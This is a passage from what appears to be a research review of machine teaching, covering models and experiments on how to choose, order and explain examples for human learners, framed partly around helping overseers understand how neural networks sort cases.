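The sum runs over all concepts $c$, and $p(t)$ is the prior. The first equation is the teacher's rule from before. The second is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choice as the likelihood. We can solve them by starting with a teacher who picks at random, working out what the learner would conclude, letting the teacher adapt to that, and repeating until nothing changes.

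Suppose the learner in the loan example sees that the system approves low incomes and rejects high ones. Two rules fit, "low only" and "low and middle", and a learner who assumes the examples were chosen at random gives each a probability of 50 percent. But a teacher whose target was "low only" could have ruled out every other rule with either of the two pairs that include the rejected middle group, so this teacher shows the ambiguous pair only 20 percent of the time. A teacher whose target was "low and middle" shows it a third of the time, because all three pairs are equally ambiguous for that target. A learner who takes this into account gives "low and middle" a probability of 62.5 percent. Another round of the same reasoning raises it to 69 percent, and with more rounds it approaches 100.

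So the learner becomes nearly certain about the middle group without seeing any decision about it. As in the trigger example, this inference is safe only if the teacher chose the examples to help. If the rule is "low only", software that picks two groups at random will show this pair a third of the time, and the cooperative learner will be confidently wrong. The equations can also have more than one solution. Starting from random choice picks one of them, but a real teacher and learner may not share that starting point.

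Shafto and colleagues tested the model in three experiments. In the first, 18 students chose points inside (positive examples) or outside (negative examples) rectangles on a board to help someone else find the rectangle. When a teacher has two points to place, the model predicts positive examples in opposite corners and negative examples just outside the edge. After adjustment for area, 87 percent of the students' positive examples were in corners and 97 percent of their negative examples were in the band nearest the rectangle. These students and 26 others who had not taught then guessed rectangles from points they were told a teacher had chosen. When both points were positive, both groups drew rectangles with the points near the corners.

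A control group of 29 did not, but those students picked their own points to ask about. The groups therefore differed in the examples they saw as well as in their beliefs about them.

The second experiment separated the two. The researchers made 27 cards showing lines of different lengths, all examples of a "widget". They asked 28 students to pick three cards for teaching, and about half chose one short, one medium and one long line, a mix that random picking would produce about 18 percent of the time. Another 84 people each saw three cards, chosen either by these teachers or at random. Regardless of how the cards had been chosen, the researchers told half of these people that a teacher had picked them and the other half that they were picked at random. People who believed a teacher had picked the cards were less willing to accept lines of other lengths as widgets, whether or not the belief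 was true. This is the cleanest of the three results, and it means that what overseers are told about the selection can change what they learn from the same examples.

The third experiment used causal structures. If a teacher switches on part A of a device twice, and parts B and C come on both times, A may drive both B and C, or A may drive B, which drives C. A teacher with the chain in mind would also have switched on B, so switching on A twice suggests that A drives both. Thirty students who had first practised teaching such structures showed all four effects that the model predicts for learners. Thirty who had not practised showed only two, and a control group showed at most one. In the first experiment, people without practice also failed to show the predicted pattern when one point was positive and the other negative.

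Shafto and colleagues suggest that the full back-and-forth reasoning is demanding, and that people who have taught can draw on their memory of which examples they used. An overseer who has only received examples may therefore infer less from them than a cooperative teacher expects. Letting overseers practise choosing examples might help, but participants in these experiments had no real partners, and the concepts were simple, with possible forms the participants had already seen.

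The learner's perception matters as well as their reasoning. Applicants 400 and 401 are ideal examples of a cut-off only if the learner can tell them apart. In a 1997 experiment by Judith Avrahami and colleagues, people teaching categories of semicircles that differed slightly in size or in the angle of a line mostly chose examples well away from the boundary. Shafto and colleagues' model produces similar choices once it includes a learner with noisy perception.

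### Misjudging how a learner learns

All of this requires the teacher to know the learner's prior, likelihood and concepts. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) examined what happens when the teacher gets some of these wrong. Their learner gives each concept a score, and every example that contradicts a concept multiplies its score by $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the *learning rate*. At $\eta=1$ a single contradiction eliminates a concept, as in the theory of teaching sets. Smaller values describe a learner who abandons concepts more gradually.

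If the teacher's estimate of the learner's prior for each concept is off by no more than 50 percent, the learner's final error is at most three times the teacher's target. This guarantee no longer holds if the teacher assigns zero probability to a concept that the learner considers plausible.

A teacher who misjudges the learning rate can ruin the lesson. Suppose there are 100 wrong concepts, each starting with the same score as the target, and the teacher has three examples that each contradict all 100. At a learning rate of 0.9, the examples reduce each wrong concept's score to a thousandth of its starting value, and the learner holds the target with 91 percent probability. If the teacher assumes this rate but the real one is 0.5, each score falls only to an eighth, and the learner holds the target with 7 percent probability when the teacher believes the lesson is over. Devidze and colleagues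 prove that for any misjudgement of the rate, there are cases where the learner ends up wrong at least half the time.

In their simulations, which used 160 pictures of moths and butterflies, teaching failed mainly because the teacher stopped at the wrong point. They suggest measuring the learner's actual progress to decide when to stop. For a human learner, this means a test on new cases. A test would not improve the examples, but it would show that three were not enough.

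### Teaching a learner whose concepts are unknown

Teaching is harder when the teacher does not know which concepts the learner is considering. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Teaching a black-box learner* that such a teacher may have to label every case if the learner gives no feedback.

Loans can illustrate one of their constructions. Ten approved applicants have positive scores on all ten measures, such as income or savings, and ten rejected applicants have negative scores on all ten. The learner judges by a cut-off on one measure, but the teacher does not know which. If the measure is income, two examples are enough: the approved applicant with the lowest income score and the rejected applicant with the highest.

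But Dasgupta and colleagues arrange the scores so that, on each measure, a different approved applicant is the weakest of those approved and a different rejected applicant is the strongest of those rejected. If the teacher leaves out the approved applicant with the weakest savings score, a learner who judges by savings can set the cut-off too high and reject that applicant. The teacher doesn't know which measure the learner uses, so it has to show all twenty applicants, however well it knows the loan system.

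Feedback changes this a great deal. In the interactive version, the teacher can quiz the learner after each batch of examples and see which cases the learner now gets wrong. The algorithm gives every case a small weight and repeatedly doubles the weights of the cases the learner gets wrong. When a case's weight passes a random threshold, the teacher shows that case as an example, so cases that the learner keeps missing are the likeliest to appear. If the smallest teaching set has $t$ examples, the learner's class has $N$ concepts and there are $m$ cases, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the lesson ends within $t\log_2(2m)$ rounds, and the expected number of examples is at most

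$$\bigl(1+t\log_2(2m)\bigr)\Bigl(\ln N+\ln\tfrac1\delta\Bigr)$$

For a cut-off among a million applicants, with $t=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 720 examples, far more than the two an informed teacher needs but far fewer than a million.

Quizzing takes the most effort because the learner might believe in one odd exception anywhere, so the teacher has to test or show every case to be sure. *Teaching a black-box learner* acknowledges that the method suits machines better than people. It worked well on machines. On an artificial dataset of 4,000 points, 19 examples in five batches brought a standard classifier to within one percentage point of the accuracy it reached with all the data. A human overseer can answer perhaps fifty questions, so the teacher needs some prior idea of which mistakes to look for.

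In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) also let the teacher set exams. Their learner is an algorithm that represents the cases by different features from the teacher's. They assume the teacher knows less about the learner's current state but more about how it learns.

### Diagnosing misconceptions during the lesson

If the teacher has a short list of likely misconceptions, a few answers may be enough to show which one a student has. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) uses fractions as an example. A student who answers 2/5 to 1/5 × 2/5 has probably applied the rule for addition, which keeps a common denominator unchanged. A student who answers 2/6 to 1/2 + 2/4 has probably applied the rule for multiplication to both the top and the bottom. The first student needs to see multiplications with equal denominators, which would not help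 the second.

The ATOM teaching method asks the student for an answer before revealing the correct one. After each answer, it finds the type of student that best explains all the answers so far, then picks the example that would most increase such a student's belief in the target concept. With simulated students, ATOM did almost as well as a teacher who knew the student's type from the start.

Ross and Andreas also tested it on people, who had ten minutes to work out a function that returned $ax+b$ for some numbers and "undefined" for others. A hint from a fictional "Dr. Smith" gave each participant one false belief, either about when the function was undefined or about the value of $b$. If the true condition is "greater than 2" and the participant believes it is "greater than 4", only the whole numbers 3 and 4 reveal the mistake, so a good teacher shows one of them early.

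Participants learned more efficiently from examples chosen by ATOM or by GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI, than from random examples. The whole advantage came from people with a false belief about when the function was undefined. ATOM identified the participant's false belief 71 percent of the time. GPT-4 did so only 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, yet it taught about as well. Good teaching must therefore depend partly on something other than identifying the false belief. Ross and Andreas noticed that GPT-4 tended to start with small numbers, which may make it easier for people to work out a formula.

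The human experiment had no teacher that chose examples carefully but ignored the student's answers, so it shows that choosing examples helps but not how much the diagnosis contributes. The researchers had also planted the misconceptions themselves and given ATOM both possibilities, whereas an overseer may have a false belief about an AI system that nobody anticipated.

More recent language models seem better at this. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, showed models the route a hypothetical learner had taken through a network of paths and asked them to reveal one connection. A Bayesian teacher who infers which connections the learner does not know about best described most models' choices. Prompts that told the models to reason this way did not reliably improve their teaching, and sometimes made it worse.

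*Teaching the Harness* (Liu and Wu, 2026) compares teaching with and without a model of the learner, a comparison missing from the experiment with the mystery function. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote instructions for a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, after forming and testing hypotheses about its limitations. The student's success rate rose from 75.0 percent to 86.5 percent, compared with 81.0 percent when the teacher had no profile of the student, so nearly half of the gain came from modelling the learner. But the student was an AI agent and the lessons were written procedures, so whether people would gain as much from well-chosen examples is an open question.

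### When teacher and learner see different similarities

Even a learner with no misconceptions has to decide which new cases each example applies to. A natural approach is to give a new case the label of the most similar example. If the teacher and the learner disagree about which cases are similar, the examples may not teach what the teacher intended. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which two parties agree about how similar cases are to one another.

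*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins et al., 2024) introduces a task called GRADE to measure how much this matters. The teacher and the student see the same items on a square grid, where nearby items count as similar, but the researchers shuffle the teacher's grid by swapping pairs of items. The two grids are less aligned when more items are swapped and when the swapped items are further apart. The teacher has a category label for every item, finds the centre of each category on its own grid and reveals one item from there. The researchers can also make the teacher less accurate by corrupting its labels.

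Suppose a teacher and a student each arrange the same 36 items on a 6 × 6 grid, with one category in each quarter. The teacher reveals the label of the middle item in each quarter of its grid, and the student gives every other item the label of the nearest example. If the two grids match, the student gets all the other items right. But if one of those examples is in the outermost corner of its quarter on the student's grid, its label is still correct, but three of the other eight items in that quarter are closer to an example from a neighbouring quarter, so the student gets them wrong.

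In the simulations, every student copied the nearest label. Among teachers with the same error rate, students did better with one who saw the items more as they did, unless the error rate was very high. Some students also learned more from a less accurate teacher who shared their view of the items than from a more accurate one who did not.

Sucholutsky and colleagues then recruited 480 people to learn from the simulated teachers. Half saw a 6 × 6 grid of blank cells and half saw a 7 × 7 grid of stick-figure dinosaurs, arranged so that similar dinosaurs were close together. The categories were either quarters or columns of the grid, and there were six levels of alignment, making 24 conditions of 20 people each. Participants saw one labelled example per category and had to label the rest.

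People generally did better with better-aligned teachers. They were about as accurate with a teacher who made no errors and had an alignment of 0.3 as with one who had a 40 percent error rate and an alignment of 0.8. The pattern was weaker for columns. The correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.86 for the dinosaurs but 0.59 for the blank cells. With six levels of alignment, a correlation of 0.59 could easily be chance. Several participants seemed not to expect columns and filled the grid with other patterns, so the teacher's model of the learner was wrong in a second way.

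No participant had a teacher that made errors. Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers changed a proportion of the correct answers afterwards and marked people's responses against the result. If people got 80 percent right with four categories, a simulated error rate of 40 percent brings the score down to about 51 percent by arithmetic alone. The comparison therefore expresses how much higher people scored with the well-aligned teacher. It does not show how people cope with false labels, which they might have noticed. A mistaken teacher would also have revealed different items, because it would have looked for the centres of the wrong groups.

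The exact figures should be treated with caution for other reasons too. Each teacher supplied only one set of examples, so the effect of an unusually good or bad set could be mistaken for an effect of alignment. The lesson had a single round, with no questions and no indication of how reliable the teacher was. The simulated students also could not change their view of which cases are similar, as real learners can.

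In further simulations, a teacher that chose examples to suit its students' grids did very well with one student, but the benefit fell quickly as the class grew, because a single set of examples had to serve students who saw the items differently. The researchers also tried assigning students to teachers by both alignment and accuracy. In one simulated school, this gave an average score of 38 percent, compared with 37 percent when everyone had the most accurate teacher and 33 percent with random assignment. In another, it did no better on average than giving everyone the most accurate teacher.

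The result matters for oversight because a neural network has its own arrangement of cases. Two photographs are close together in it if they produce similar activations, but people often see different similarities. Suppose software explains the wolf classifier by showing the photographs at the centre of its "wolf" cluster. If the classifier groups pictures by background, those may be photographs of bright, even snow with some animal in them. An overseer who groups pictures by animal will extend each label to the wrong cases, even if the software reports the classifier's decisions accurately. The software should instead choose examples by their position in the overseer's own arrangement, which it would first have to estimate.

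But GRADE tests a favourable case. Its categories were blocks or columns on the student's grid, so a teacher who adopted the student's view could always find good examples. The cases that belong to a network's internal concept may be close together in its activations but scattered in the overseer's arrangement. An overseer who copied the label of the nearest example would then fail, however well the teacher understood them. A few examples would work only if they also taught the overseer a new way to judge which cases are alike.

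## Experiments on choosing examples for human learners

The simplest way to test a learner model is to use it to choose examples for people, then compare their scores with the scores of people who saw random examples. Researchers usually do this with categories such as butterfly species, because they already know the right answers and can mark every response.

### STRICT and the learner who switches rules

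*Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2014) presents STRICT, a method for teaching crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online, to label large collections of images accurately. STRICT assumes that the learner holds one rule at a time, starting with one drawn at random from a prior and keeping it as long as the examples fit. When an example contradicts the rule, the learner draws again, and is less likely to draw a rule that the examples so far have contradicted.

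How much less likely depends on how confidently the rule was wrong. Each rule $h$ gives an image $x$ a score $h(x)$, whose sign is the predicted label and whose size is the rule's confidence. If the correct label is $y$, which is either 1 or −1, each contradiction multiplies the rule's weight by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,h(x)\,y}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ means a stricter learner. At $\alpha=2$, the value Singla and colleagues chose for their crowd workers, a rule keeps 12 percent of its weight after being wrong with confidence 1, and 45 percent after being wrong with confidence 0.1. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, a single contradiction eliminates a rule.

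The paper includes a lemma that is not quite true of the learner it describes. The lemma says that the share of learners holding each rule always matches these weights, rescaled to add up to 1, which would let a teacher plan for a whole crowd without knowing what any one worker thinks. Suppose half of the learners start with the target and half with a single wrong rule, and an example cuts the wrong rule's weight to 12 percent of its previous value. Its rescaled weight is then 11 percent, but only the half who held the wrong rule draw again, so about 5 percent of all learners end up with it. The figures agree, and the lemma holds, if a contradicted learner instead keeps the old rule with a probability of 12 percent and draws again otherwise. The rest of the method uses only the weights, so this change does not affect it.

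To choose examples, STRICT multiplies each wrong rule's weight by its error, the share of teaching images it mislabels. It then repeatedly adds to the lesson the image that removes the most weighted error. Suppose two wrong rules for telling insects apart each have a weight of 0.3. The colour rule mislabels half of the images, and the head-size rule mislabels a tenth. An image that the colour rule gets confidently wrong cuts that rule's weight by 88%, which removes 0.3 × 0.88 × 0.5, or about 0.13, of weighted error. An image that the head-size rule gets equally wrong removes only 0.026. STRICT therefore deals with the colour rule first, unless one image contradicts both rules.

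Finding the smallest adequate set is at least as hard as set cover, so a greedy method is a sensible compromise. Singla and colleagues prove that theirs brings the learner's expected error down to $\varepsilon$ with at most this many examples:

$$\mathrm{OPT}\!\left(\frac{P_0(h^*)\,\varepsilon}{2}\right)\ln\frac{1}{P_0(h^*)\,\varepsilon}$$

Here $P_0(h^*)$ is the learner's prior for the target, and $\mathrm{OPT}(e)$ is the size of the smallest set that reaches an error of $e$. With 339 equally likely rules and an acceptable error of 10 percent, STRICT needs at most about eight times as many examples as the smallest set that reaches an error of 0.015 percent. That set may be much larger than the smallest one that reaches 10 percent.

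The guarantee assumes that people learn as the model describes, that the target is among their candidate rules, and that the teacher knows their prior. It also covers only errors on the teaching images. For rules that divide the images with a straight line or flat surface, a further theorem limits the number of examples to $8\ln^2(2/\varepsilon)$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, or about 72 for an error of 10 percent. But the theorem requires at least that many images in every region formed by the rules. Even two crossing lines make four regions, which would need 288 images, and none of the experiments had more than 160. How well STRICT teaches people therefore has to be tested by experiment.

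### Results with crowd workers

Singla and colleagues ran three tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for crowd work. In one, 780 workers learned to tell apart two imaginary insects that differed in the size and colour of their heads relative to their bodies. In another, 300 workers separated butterflies from moths. In the third, 520 workers distinguished an endangered woodpecker from two similar species. Workers guessed the label of each teaching image before seeing the right answer and then labelled 10 or 16 new images without feedback.

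The teacher needed candidate rules that workers might plausibly hold. For the butterflies, 60 other workers first labelled the teaching images. Software used their answers to infer a map of how the images looked to them and a rule for each worker. The researchers then sampled 15 of these rules. For the woodpeckers, the researchers used 339 simple combinations of features such as a red crown or a plain belly.

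Workers taught by STRICT made significantly fewer errors than untaught workers in all three tasks. The evidence that STRICT beats random examples is weaker. Its error curves were lower in every task, but the p-values were 0.05 for the insects and 0.07 for the woodpeckers, and the paper gives none for the butterflies. The paper also plots the error rates without stating the size of the gap. The test compared group averages at each lesson length. With 60 workers per group, the insect task had 13 groups, which fits one untaught group and three teaching methods at four lengths. If so, the test of STRICT against random examples compared four pairs of averages.

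The third teaching method was a greedy set-cover teacher, which assumes that learners discard a rule as soon as one example contradicts it. STRICT beat it on the insects (p = 0.05) and more clearly on the woodpeckers (p = 0.002). The set-cover teacher starts with difficult images, then picks the rest at random once its assumption wrongly implies that the learner has found the target rule. A teacher that assumes a perfect learner can therefore do worse than one that allows for mistakes.

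The teacher may not need to know the learner's exact $\alpha$. In simulations with the insects, a teacher that assumed any $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 did about as well as one that knew the true value. This result is more encouraging than the worst cases that Devidze and colleagues identified. However, STRICT fixes its sequence of examples in advance, so it cannot respond to a student's answers as the ATOM teacher of Ross and Andreas can.

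### Adding explanations to the images

A label does not show which part of an image matters. STRICT also tends to pick outliers. A linear rule's confidence grows with distance from its boundary, so an outlier can strongly contradict many wrong rules but teach a person little about ordinary cases. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) addressed both problems with a method called EXPLAIN.

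EXPLAIN shows the learner a heat map of the regions that led a neural network to the correct category, alternating with the plain image every half second. It extends STRICT's score with a preference for images that have sharply concentrated heat maps and are close to others of the same category. The paper presents these preferences as part of how the learner updates. However, they multiply every rule's weight by the same amount and would cancel when the weights are rescaled, so they are better understood as a judgment about which images teach well.

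About 40 crowd workers took part in each condition. They learned from 20 images to recognise five butterfly species, three retinal conditions (one of them healthy) or three handwritten Chinese characters, and then labelled 20 new images chosen at random. The table gives the average percentage correct.

| Task | Guessing | Random images | Random images with heat maps | STRICT | EXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
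| Butterflies | 20 | 65.2 | 67.3 | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| Retinas | 33 | 51.1 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 72.4 |
| Chinese characters | 33 | 47.1 | 58.9 | 51.9 | 46.4 |

With groups this small, a gap of less than about five points could easily be chance, so the butterfly results hardly distinguish the methods. On the retinas, choosing the images raised scores by nearly 14 points without heat maps and 10 points with them. Adding heat maps to random images raised scores by about 12 points for both the retinas and the characters. EXPLAIN's gains over plain random images therefore come partly from the heat maps and can't be attributed to the choice of images alone.

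On the Chinese characters, people taught with EXPLAIN scored 13 points lower than people taught with random images and the same kind of heat map. Everyone in the EXPLAIN group saw the same sequence, and the fourth image looked very different from the previous image of the same character. Most people got it wrong, and the group still did poorly on that character in the test. Random selection gave each person a different sequence, so no single bad image could affect the whole group.

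Mac Aodha and colleagues suspected that EXPLAIN, which represented the images by the network's features, had relied on the wrong similarities. They asked 51 workers to group the characters by appearance and built a new map from the answers. They also replaced the automatic scores for the clarity of the heat maps with their own judgements. With both changes, EXPLAIN's result rose from 46 to 65 percent. This agrees with the finding of Sucholutsky and colleagues that people learn more from teachers who see the same similarities as they do. But STRICT, which ignores the clarity scores, improved by only one point with the new map, so the new scores may explain much of EXPLAIN's gain.

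*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) gives cleaner evidence about selection, because some of its groups differed from the controls only in which images they saw. The researchers used a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. The score it gives the correct category predicts how often people recognise the image. For the first three quarters of the lesson, the researchers drew from the images that these scores predicted would be easier. In one version, they shuffled these images so that they didn't progress from easy to hard.

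Participants learned four moth species or four types of skin lesion from 128 images, then labelled 40 random ones. Each selection group had about 30 people and each control group about 60. People trained on the shuffled selection labelled 58 percent of the moths correctly, compared with 47 percent for those trained on random images. For skin lesions, the scores were 45 and 38 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent in both tasks. The selection groups also finished training faster. Easier training images improved scores even though the test was no easier. Talbot and colleagues suggest that easy images show the relevant features more clearly and contain fewer distractions. They also warn that such images may come from a narrow part of a category, such as melanomas on pale skin.

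### Networks that invent codes

In STRICT and EXPLAIN, researchers must specify how the learner reasons. They can instead train one neural network as the student and another as the teacher, so that the teacher learns which examples work. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) found that whether people can make sense of the teacher's examples depends on how the networks are trained.

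If both networks train together, each can adapt to the other, so an example need not resemble its concept. OpenAI's *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* (2018), an introduction to the research, describes a hypothetical pair that conveys "dog" with pictures of llamas and motorcycles. Theorists try to exclude this kind of collusion, but here it arises from ordinary training.

Milli and colleagues instead trained the student alone on random, genuine examples of each concept, then froze it and trained the teacher to choose examples for it. In a task with rectangles, a student that has only seen points inside the target learns to guess rectangles that contain every point it sees. The teacher can't change this, so it does best by giving points near opposite corners. Human teachers make the same choice. Jointly trained networks also conveyed the rectangle with two points, but the points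 had no clear relation to it.

Freezing the student seems essential. When the researchers first trained the student on random examples and then trained both networks together, the networks still developed a code, and the examples were no easier to interpret than with joint training from the start. One round of training the student and then the teacher was enough, as further rounds did not help.

The researchers compared the chosen examples with strategies that people would find natural. One set of pictures varied in size, colour, shape and border. A good pair for teaching "red" is a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, which share only their colour. The frozen-student teacher chose pairs that shared only the required properties 87 percent of the time. Random pairs met this condition 36 percent of the time, and pairs from jointly trained networks never did. For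 categories arranged in a tree, such as "ape", the natural strategy is to pick two members from different branches, such as an orangutan and a siamang. The frozen-student teacher always did this, and the jointly trained one did so at most 20 percent of the time.

Two experiments then tested the frozen-student teacher's examples on people. In one, 80 crowd workers learned ten concepts, such as "red", from two examples of each, and sorted four new pictures per concept. The 40 who saw the teacher's examples got 76 percent right, compared with 71 percent for the 40 who saw random examples. Guessing would give 50 percent.

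The other experiment used concepts with two typical line lengths, such as 4 and 16. Sixty people saw two lines for each of ten concepts and then rated five test lines. They got a concept right only if all five ratings were correct, which would happen about 3.5 percent of the time with random ratings. The group with the teacher's examples got 18 percent of the concepts right, and the group with random examples got 8 percent. The differences in both experiments were statistically significant, but neither experiment tested people on examples from jointly trained networks. The human results show that the frozen-student teacher beats random selection. The evidence that the order of training matters comes from the comparison with natural strategies.

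Milli and colleagues suggest that many people expected a single cluster of lengths and assumed that every line between the two examples belonged. This can't be the whole explanation, because four of the ten concepts had neighbouring lengths with no test line between them. In the other task, people put too much weight on colour. The frozen student was trained on the researchers' own concepts, so it had none of these biases. Training a teacher with a frozen student can keep it from inventing a code, but does not give it a correct model of the human learner.

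### Typical and diverse examples

EXPLAIN favors images typical of their category, while the teacher in the picture task favors pairs that differ as much as the concept allows. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) studied which kind of example people choose when they teach.

Twenty-four adults saw the members of three imaginary species. Each species formed a continuous series, with one creature gradually turning into another. Participants imagined that they were training new astrobiologists and picked one, two or three members of each species as teaching examples.

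When people picked one example, they disagreed. The midpoint was the most popular choice, at 26 percent, but each end of the series got 12.5 percent, and overall the picks were no closer to the middle than random ones. When people picked more than one, they favoured variety. Two picks were on average about 60 percent of the series apart, compared with 38 percent for random pairs. With three picks, the outermost two were about 91 percent apart, compared with 57 percent for random trios. The most popular pair was the two ends, and the most popular trio added the middle. The teachers in Shafto and colleagues' experiment with lines often chose a similar mix.

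Qiu and colleagues compared the picks with several possible strategies. To teach "mammal", a teacher could choose the most typical members, such as dogs and cats, or the most diverse ones, such as whales and bats. Another option is to choose a set that represents the whole category together, such as otters and elephants. This *joint representativeness* means choosing a set $S$ of $M$ examples that achieves

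$$\max_{|S|=M}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{j\in S}\ \mathrm{sim}(i,j)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity of members $i$ and $j$ according to an image-recognition network. Each of the category's $N$ members counts by its similarity to the nearest chosen example. A second example close to the first adds little, so the formula discourages repetition without rewarding extremes.

The researchers measured each strategy's error as the difference between its picks and people's in typicality and spread, with 0 being a perfect match. For pairs, using the network that matched people better, the error was 0.43 for choosing the most typical members, 0.18 for choosing the most diverse, 0.12 for joint representativeness, and 0.06 for joint representativeness combined with diversity. With another network, joint representativeness alone had the lowest error for pairs. For trios, choosing the most typical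 members had an error of 0.52, while the other three strategies had errors of 0.03 or 0.04.

Diversity alone also doesn't determine which third example to choose. If the first two examples are at 0 and 1 on a scale, the three pairwise distances add up to 2 wherever the third example falls between them. Covering the whole category, however, is a reason to choose one in the middle.

The study didn't use these picks to teach anyone, so it shows which examples people consider good but not whether they are right. It also used simple categories with no gaps, where choosing the two ends works well because a learner can correctly assume that everything in between belongs. The same assumption misled people on the concepts with two separate line lengths. Two distant examples can show how far a concept extends, but not that it has a gap in the middle.

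Someone who cannot yet see what distinguishes two moths probably needs clear, typical examples of each, while someone who can already see that a shape is red, large and square probably needs diverse examples that vary in size and shape. The moth and picture results fit this explanation, but no experiment here compared both kinds of example on both kinds of task.

### Known categories and a model's own concept

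These experiments all score human learners on agreement with the researchers' labels, rather than on whether they learned how a particular network sorts the same cases. Several design choices that make sense for teaching a true category would be harmful if the goal were to teach the network's sorting instead.

Singla and colleagues deleted the teaching images that their target rule mislabelled, and Mac Aodha and colleagues did the same with their best linear rule. This keeps some confusing exceptions out of a lesson on butterflies. Talbot and colleagues favoured images on which the network gave the correct category a high score. A lesson for an overseer, however, would need to keep the exceptions and include the images the network gets wrong.

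The remedy for the Chinese characters was to rebuild the lesson around the similarities that people see. This might also fail for an internal concept, because people may see no similarities among its members. STRICT likewise took its candidate rules for butterflies from workers' own answers, which would be unlikely to include a rule that only a network uses.

Scoring against the truth can penalise a learner who understands the network well. In the retina task, the heat maps came from a network, but specialists supplied the correct answers. A participant who had learned the network's rule perfectly would have lost a point each time the network was wrong.

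## Experiments on the order of examples and on contrast

The smallest set of examples that can teach a single cut-off is the two cases closest to it, one on each side. Human teachers tend to choose other cases. In *How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, 2011), 31 people placed photographs of ordinary things, such as food, furniture and animals, along a ruler by how easily someone could pick each thing up with one hand, and marked each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then taught the distinction to a humanlike robot by holding up cards, using as few as they felt necessary.

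Nobody started near the boundary. Twenty people began with the card they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with some other card. They used about eight cards on average. When the researchers asked why they had not started at the boundary, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

After the first card, the lessons differed. Khan and colleagues count 14 people who started from both ends, 14 who went along the ruler in one direction and 3 who showed only graspable things. They say the first group followed a *curriculum*, an order of examples that usually runs from easy to hard. The evidence for this is fairly weak. They assigned most of its members to the group only because their first two cards had different labels. They also plot the gap between the closest two cards with opposite labels, which shrinks as the lessons go on. But a new card can never widen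 that gap, so it would shrink with cards in random order too.

Their explanation for starting at the extremes is that the learner does not know which property matters. Suppose the learner considers cut-offs on several scales, such as graspability, weight and brightness, each running from 0 to 1. The true rule is a cut-off at ½ on one of them. The teacher shows a member at position $a$ on that scale and a non-member at position $b$. On every scale, any cut-off between the two cases still fits, and the learner picks at random from all of these. If $c$ is the total distance between the two cases on the irrelevant scales, the learner's expected error is

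$$R=\frac{(a-\tfrac12)^2+(\tfrac12-b)^2+c}{2\,(a-b+c)}$$

With ten scales, $c$ is about 3, because two random positions are on average a third of a scale apart. If the pair is at the boundary, almost no cut-offs survive on the relevant scale, so the learner almost certainly picks a cut-off on an irrelevant scale and is wrong half the time. If the pair is at the two ends, a quarter of the surviving cut-offs are on the relevant scale, and the error falls to about 44 percent.

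Further examples soon eliminate the irrelevant scales. After four members and four non-members, the probability that a cut-off on any given irrelevant scale can separate the two groups is only 2 in 70. The teacher can then concentrate on locating the cut-off. With ten scales, the best positions for the first four members are roughly 0.94, 0.82, 0.70 and 0.61.

The result depends on how the learner picks a rule. If the learner first chose one of the ten scales at random and then a cut-off on it, the boundary pair would give a lower error (45 percent) than the extreme pair (47.5 percent). A teacher who allows for imprecise perception would also start with clear cases. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and never learned anything, so the experiment shows how people like to teach, but not whether learners benefit.

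### Easy cases first

Davies, Roling and colleagues (1996), in *Design of training schedules for medical-image readers*, trained people to find a dark spot in an image. One group spent four days on easy images and a final day on difficult ones, and another did the reverse. Practice on easy images helped people with difficult ones, but not vice versa.

In a larger experiment, Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2025, *Curriculum learning in humans and neural networks*) showed 200 people clouds of moving dots. Participants had to press one key if the dots were mostly yellow and moving up or mostly blue and moving down, and another key for the other two combinations. The researchers made the task harder by reducing the share of dots moving in the same direction from 100 to 40 percent. On a difficult final test, people whose training had gradually become harder did better than people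 who had trained only on difficult trials. They also did better than people who had trained at the same levels of difficulty in random order, so the order itself made a difference.

The results are less clear for medical images. In *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018) taught 62 students to tell melanomas from harmless skin lesions. Their software rated an image as easy if most of the images that people found similar to it belonged to its category. One group trained on easy, then medium, then hard images, and the other trained in the reverse order.

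The easy-first group did much better on the medium images, which both groups saw midway through training. But the groups did not differ significantly on 48 new images immediately after training. Two weeks later, the easy-first group had forgotten less about easy and medium images but not about hard ones. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a large difference (0.8 standard deviations), so they could easily have missed a moderate one. They also had no random-order group, so the experiment cannot show whether either order is better than a random one.

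The L-WISE experiments of Talbot and colleagues give the best evidence on machine-optimised sequences. Their software selected easier images and could also enhance an image by changing its pixels slightly so that a neural network recognised the correct category more strongly. In one moth species, for example, this enlarged the spots on the wings. The software halved the permitted change after each block of training and used unaltered images in the last two blocks. The table gives the average percentage correct on ordinary test images, where guessing would give 25 percent.

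| Training images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 47 | 38 |
| Easier images, from easy to hard | 49 | 44 |
| Easier images, shuffled | 58 | 45 |
| Enhanced images, strongest changes first | 58 | 45 |
| Enhanced images, shuffled | 53 | 39 |
| Easier and enhanced images, in order | 60 | 47 |

Ordering the easier images did not help, and on the moths it did significantly worse than shuffling them. For the enhanced images, order seems to have mattered, perhaps because people first learned where to look from exaggerated features and then practised finding them at their normal strength. Combining both methods did not raise scores significantly above the better one alone, though people finished the training 20 to 23 percent faster than the control groups.

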